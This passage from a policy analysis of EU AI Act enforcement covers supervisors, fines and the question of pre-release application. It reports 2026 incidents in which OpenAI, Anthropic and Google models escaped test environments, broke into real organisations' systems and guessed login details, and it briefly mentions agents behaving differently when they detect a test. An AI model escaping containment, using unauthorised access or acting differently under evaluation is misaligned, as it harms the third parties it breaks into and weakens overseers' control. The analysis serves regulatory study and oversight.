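National authorities can request documents, inspect premises and test systems. For high-risk systems, Article 74 gives them access to training and testing data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other ways of testing have proved insufficient. If an agent presents a risk and breaches the Act, authorities can order its provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

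Applicants can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. A national equality body can also obtain documents about the agent, but since the AI Omnibus it has to request them through that authority. The European Union says this does not limit any right these bodies have under other laws to request documents directly from a company.

Each member state has one or more authorities, so interpretations may diverge. For example, an Irish authority might accept one click as approval for fifty rejections, while a German one might not. The AI Board brings the member states together but only advises and coordinates, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Harmonised standards would reduce the divergence, but most are unfinished.

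### How high the fines can go

Article 99 sets the ceilings for fines on AI systems, and both national authorities and the AI Office apply them. Each ceiling is a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. The table compares the ceilings for a laboratory with EUR 10 billion in turnover and a start-up with EUR 20 million.

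| Breach | Laboratory | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | EUR 700 million | EUR 1.4 million |
| High-risk or transparency duties | EUR 300 million | EUR 600,000 |
| Misleading information to authorities | EUR 100 million | EUR 200,000 |
| Duties for models (Article 101) | EUR 300 million | Not applicable, since it provides no model |

The AI Omnibus extended the lower cap on fines to small mid-cap enterprises, which are too big to count as small or medium-sized but are not yet large, except for prohibited practices. A mid-cap with EUR 100 million in turnover can therefore be fined at most EUR 3 million for an agent that hides that it is AI, but up to EUR 35 million for one that illegally manipulates people.

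Article 75c(4) also lets the AI Office apply the 3% tier beyond the breaches listed in Article 99(4), to a breach of any applicable provision, such as the duty to support AI literacy. For a start-up under national supervision, the penalty for breaching that duty depends on national law.

### Two similar agents

Suppose a laboratory and an independent start-up each sell the retailer an agent that ranks applicants, and both agents use the laboratory's model.

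| Question | Laboratory's agent | Start-up's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the model? | AI Office | AI Office |
| Who supervises the agent's provider? | AI Office | National authority |
| Who supervises the retailer? | National authority | National authority |
| Who receives the provider's serious incident reports? | AI Office | Authority of the country where the incident occurred |
| Who can fine the agent's provider? | AI Office | National authority or court |

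The same high-risk rules apply to both agents from December 2027. Until then, the authorities can check, for example, whether the agents' emails comply with Article 50.

The European Union justifies central supervision by pointing to the reach of such systems and their link to models that the Commission already supervises. Central supervision is also practical, because the AI Office can compare the model's test results with the agent's behaviour. A national authority investigating the start-up's agent has to ask the AI Office for the model's documentation.

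Central supervision can also leave two authorities each investigating only part of the same mistake. If the laboratory's agent wrongly rejects applicants in Rotterdam, the Dutch authority can investigate how the retailer used it but not how the laboratory designed it. The authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

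A company can come under a different supervisor without changing its agent. If the laboratory that provides the model buys the start-up that provides the agent, the two companies form one group and the AI Office supervises the agent. Ordinary fine-tuning does not change the supervisor, because the laboratory remains the provider of the model.

Who supervises is less clear when a staffing agency sells the laboratory's agent under its own brand. The agency becomes the provider, but the laboratory still developed both the model and the system, which is the test in Article 75(1). A literal reading would require the AI Office to supervise the agency. It would also require the AI Office to supervise the haulage firm that repurposes a laboratory's general assistant for recruitment, although a national authority is much better placed to visit a company with 300 employees.

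### Agents that left their test environments

The first major test of these rules concerns laboratories' internal testing rather than a product on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

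Google followed on 18 September, after a Gemini model had gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test by finding information online and guessing login details. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also describes an earlier incident, in May, in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

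By 1 August, the Commission was discussing the first cases with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). It gained the power to fine model providers the next day. In late August it used its new powers for the first time, sending leading developers requests for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

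The safety requests cover how providers secure their models, allow external testing and monitor models after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on the loss of control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

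Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's report does not appear to concern Google. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings against either company or any finding that either had broken the law.

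### Does the Act apply before release?

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). But the laboratories can argue that the rules do not apply to testing, and several passages of the Act support this reading.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) distinguishes this product-oriented research from scientific research, which Article 2(6) exempts separately. A company testing its next commercial model would normally have to rely on Article 2(8).

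The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 adds that providers' obligations should apply once their models are on the market. On this reading, a model that has never been placed on the market is not a GPAI model and has no provider in the legal sense, so nobody owes the duties in Article 55.

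Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market". He thinks experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a company releases a model.

Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A company that meant to keep its agent in a simulation was not doing such testing, even if the simulation failed and the agent broke into a real company. There is a stronger argument that the company was testing in real world conditions if it deliberately gave the agent internet access. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing is often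 blurred.

The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that providers of the most advanced models must meet their duties from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its best argument is the wording of Article 55(1)(b), which covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. If the duty began only at release, the word "development" would add little. The duty to notify the Commission of such a model can also apply before training starts, and Recital 114 refers to measures throughout the model's lifecycle.

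The purpose of Article 55 also suggests that it applies before release. An agent that escapes from a laboratory can do the same damage as one that escapes from a customer's server, so a duty to prevent loss of control would have a large gap if it didn't cover the months before release.

A laboratory could answer that "development" in Article 55(1)(b) describes where a risk comes from, not when the duty begins. If someone tampered with training data, for example, the provider would have to deal with the resulting risk when it released the model. This reading fits less well with the early notification duty, although the legislature may have wanted the Commission to know about powerful models before it could regulate them.

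Much may depend on which model the agents were using. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a provider's further development after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If an agent ran on a new version of a model already on sale in the EU, the provider has little basis for claiming that the model was not yet on the market. The claim is much stronger for an entirely new model.

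Even then, a company that later released the new model would have to consider the escape in its risk assessment. The Commission could examine that assessment without deciding when the duties began. This may be the Commission's safest option, because it avoids the research exemption and focuses on how the company responded to a clear warning.

The Code of Practice covers more of the testing phase than the Act clearly does. Its Safety and Security chapter refers to development before release and includes measures for unreleased models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could examine whether the companies are keeping their commitments, such as reassessing risks after serious incidents. A voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act excludes, but a signatory that had promised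 to assess a risk would find it awkward to argue that it had no duty to do so.

The dispute over when the duties begin also affects incident reports. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report on the RubyGems incident. OpenAI may not have owed one if the duties begin only at release, depending on which models were involved. If the duties cover the whole lifecycle, the missing report could itself be a breach that is easier to prove than a poor risk assessment.

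On balance, the Commission has the better case for any model the company had already released in some version. For a model not released in any version, the Commission would have to persuade the Court of Justice to give the word "development" more weight than two explicit exclusions. It would also have to show a systemic risk "at Union level", which may be why it asked whether the breaches affected European organisations.

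Winning that argument would still leave the Commission without some of the powers it needs. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these measures do little about a model that is not on the market. Asking the provider to reduce the risk would be more useful. Pandit mentions restricting internet access until a company has solved the safety problem. He also points out that a provider can simply say it has shut down one model and moved to another.

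Other laws apply to testing whatever the Court decides, because Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with them. Gori refers to the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control without the manufacturer's consent. He asks whether this argument is enough when an agent escapes, or whether authorities should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

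### What the AI Office has the staff to check

Shortly before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The figures of 40 and 160 may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the team would probably have to become several times larger to meet that recommendation.

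A rough calculation suggests that reviews and investigations could take up nearly all the time of 40 people at the AI Office. Suppose there are 15 models with systemic risk, the office reviews two versions of each Model Report a year, and each review occupies four people for six weeks. The reviews would take 720 person-weeks, or about 41% of the staff's time if each person works 44 weeks a year. Two investigations that each occupied ten people for a year would take another 50%. That would leave the equivalent of fewer than four people to evaluate models and supervise the laboratories' own agents.

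The AI Office will therefore probably rely on the providers' own tests and examine only a few of them closely. Documents can show that a provider never tested its model with a web browser, but they are less likely to show that it tested the model badly, or that an agent behaved differently because it detected the test. The AI Office can find these problems only by repeating some of the tests.

The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and appoint others for evaluations. In cases about AI systems, it can recover the full cost of its work from a company that has broken the rules. It has also opened confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may be its most effective tool for supervising internal testing, because a laboratory's engineers can see an agent leave a test environment, while outsiders can see this only if the agent reaches one of their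 own systems.

The AI Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on annual budget negotiations. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers to act but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise.

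National authorities face a similar problem, though it gets less public attention. The European Commission says effective enforcement also depends on member states designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources. From December 2027, they will have to check high-risk agents from thousands of companies, most of which will have assessed their own agents. An authority with five specialists could perhaps examine a few dozen agents a year in depth. It would then inspect most providers for the first time only after a complaint or a serious incident.
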